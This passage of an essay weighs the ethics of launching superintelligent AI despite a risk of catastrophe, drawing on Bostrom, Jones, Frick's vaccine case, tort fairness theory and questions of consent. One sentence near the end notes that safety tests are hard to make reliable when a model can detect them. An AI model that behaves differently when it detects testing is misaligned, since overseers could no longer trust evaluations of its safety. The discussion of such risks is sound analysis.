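That calculation compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people adopted it 20 years later, nearly all future generations would still live longer. Concern for future generations can therefore justify a huge gamble only if no safer approach could bring the same benefits later.

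### Frick's three vaccines

An average benefit doesn't show who bears the losses. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes and criticises a thought experiment that the philosopher Johann Frick uses to explore this problem. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second gives every child a 99.9% chance of full protection and a 0.1% chance of none. A third fully protects 999,000 children but does nothing for 1,000 others whose identities we know.

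About 1,000 children die with either the second vaccine or the third. Frick would choose the second over the paralysing vaccine, but not the third. As a contractualist, he thinks an action is right if we can justify it to each person it affects. With the second vaccine, each child faces a 0.1% risk of death before anyone is vaccinated. That is a better prospect than certain paralysis, so we can tell every parent that we did the best for their child. With the third, we could not say that to the parents of the 1,000 children we had knowingly left to die.

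Rüger imagines that a test has identified the 1,000 children but a computer failure has destroyed the results. As far as anyone knows, each child now faces a 0.1% risk, so Frick would have to permit a vaccine that he would forbid if the results had survived. Rüger does not think losing the results can make that much moral difference.

The argument for gambling on superintelligence is open to the same objection. Bostrom notes that the *p* in his formula can also stand for the share of people who die. If a launch were certain to kill nine people in ten, at random, and give the rest 1,400 years of life, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140. The launch would pass his test, but hardly anyone would think it acceptable. Jones acknowledges a related limit in his model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many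 people think extinction is worse.

Frick's reasoning also can't settle when to launch. Suppose a ten-year wait would cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Waiting would be better for a ten-year-old, who will almost certainly still be alive, but a 90-year-old would probably die before the launch, so neither date is best for both. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict and argues that giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor would favour an earlier launch.

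### Who bears the risk and who gets the benefit?

Another way to judge fairness is to ask whether people endanger each other equally. Two careful drivers on the same road do, but a pilot flying over a farmhouse endangers the family inside, who pose no similar danger to him. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that someone who imposes such a one-sided risk should pay for the harm it causes, unless he has an excuse. *Rethinking Liability for Vaccine Injury* (Apolinsky and Van Detta, 2010) applies his theory to vaccines and argues that FDA approval should not take away injured people's right to compensation.

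AI developers impose a one-sided risk on everyone who does not build AI. But Fletcher's theory is about who should pay after an injury, and nobody could pay or receive compensation after human extinction. The same problem limits *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, which considers compensation for groups who can expect to lose from an activity that benefits others. If compensation makes a one-sided risk fair, a risk that rules out compensation is harder to defend.

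Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, thinks Fletcher focused on the wrong factor, and that it matters more which side could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. The public could do little to avoid an AI catastrophe, which counts against the developers. The benefits might reach almost everyone, and if they do, that would count in the developers' favour.

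In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A farmer in a poor country bears the same risk of extinction from AI as a shareholder in an AI company, but she might wait years longer for medicines developed with AI, as poor countries did for rotavirus vaccines. Promising that AI will benefit everyone would not meet Hansson's condition; companies or governments would need arrangements that actually got the medicines to her.

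### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that nobody can avoid weighing one person's loss against another's gain. Fried (2015) makes this argument against contractualists such as Frick in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*. Roads, aircraft and vaccines all kill some people, so a rule against exposing anyone to a risk of death would forbid almost everything useful. Once we allow some of these risks, we have to decide how many deaths a benefit is worth.

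Delay also harms people. A woman who dies of cancer during a ten-year pause in AI development did not consent to the pause, just as her neighbours did not consent to AI. She would be hard to identify, like the patients who died waiting for drugs during the drug lag, but that does not make her death matter less.

This is a good answer to anyone who would reject every risk to unwilling people, but a weaker one to Hansson, who allows risks to people who share fairly in the benefits. Consequentialists would not automatically accept the risk either. Those who count future generations would usually wait if waiting made AI much safer.

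### Where the answer turns

In Jones's second model, with 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from adopting AI is 4.9% if AI only makes people richer and 29% if it also doubles their lifespans. The probability of catastrophe matters most when it falls between these limits. Evan Hubinger's estimate was above 10%. At a risk of 10%, adopting AI would be worthwhile only if it also doubled lifespans. It would be worthwhile even without longer lives if the risk were 1%, and would not be worthwhile even with them if the risk were 40%.

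A slower route to the same benefits can reverse that result. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, a drop of 8 percentage points. At today's death rate, about 7.5% of the people now alive would die during the wait. If only people now alive count, the choice is close, even on the generous assumption that AI would have saved everyone who died in those ten years. Waiting is clearly better if future generations also count.

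Launching is irreversible, which is a further reason to learn more first. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and a year of testing would show which. The average risk is 10%, below the 13% limit in the simplified table for a risk aversion of 2. Launching now therefore looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 6.21 against 6 for life as it is. But people who tested first could launch if the risk was 1% and hold off if it was 19%, which would raise the expected value to about 6.42, before subtracting the value lost to a year's delay. Bostrom also finds that testing improves the expected result if decision-makers act on what they learn. The tests would also have to be reliable, which is hard to achieve when a model can detect them.

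Even a good gamble does not give a company the right to make it for everyone without their consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A vote would still leave out future generations, and a majority could overrule the people with most to lose. But it would be closer to the surgery in Bostrom's analogy, where the patient hears the risks and decides. At present AI companies make most of these decisions, and their owners stand to gain far more than the average person if the gamble succeeds.
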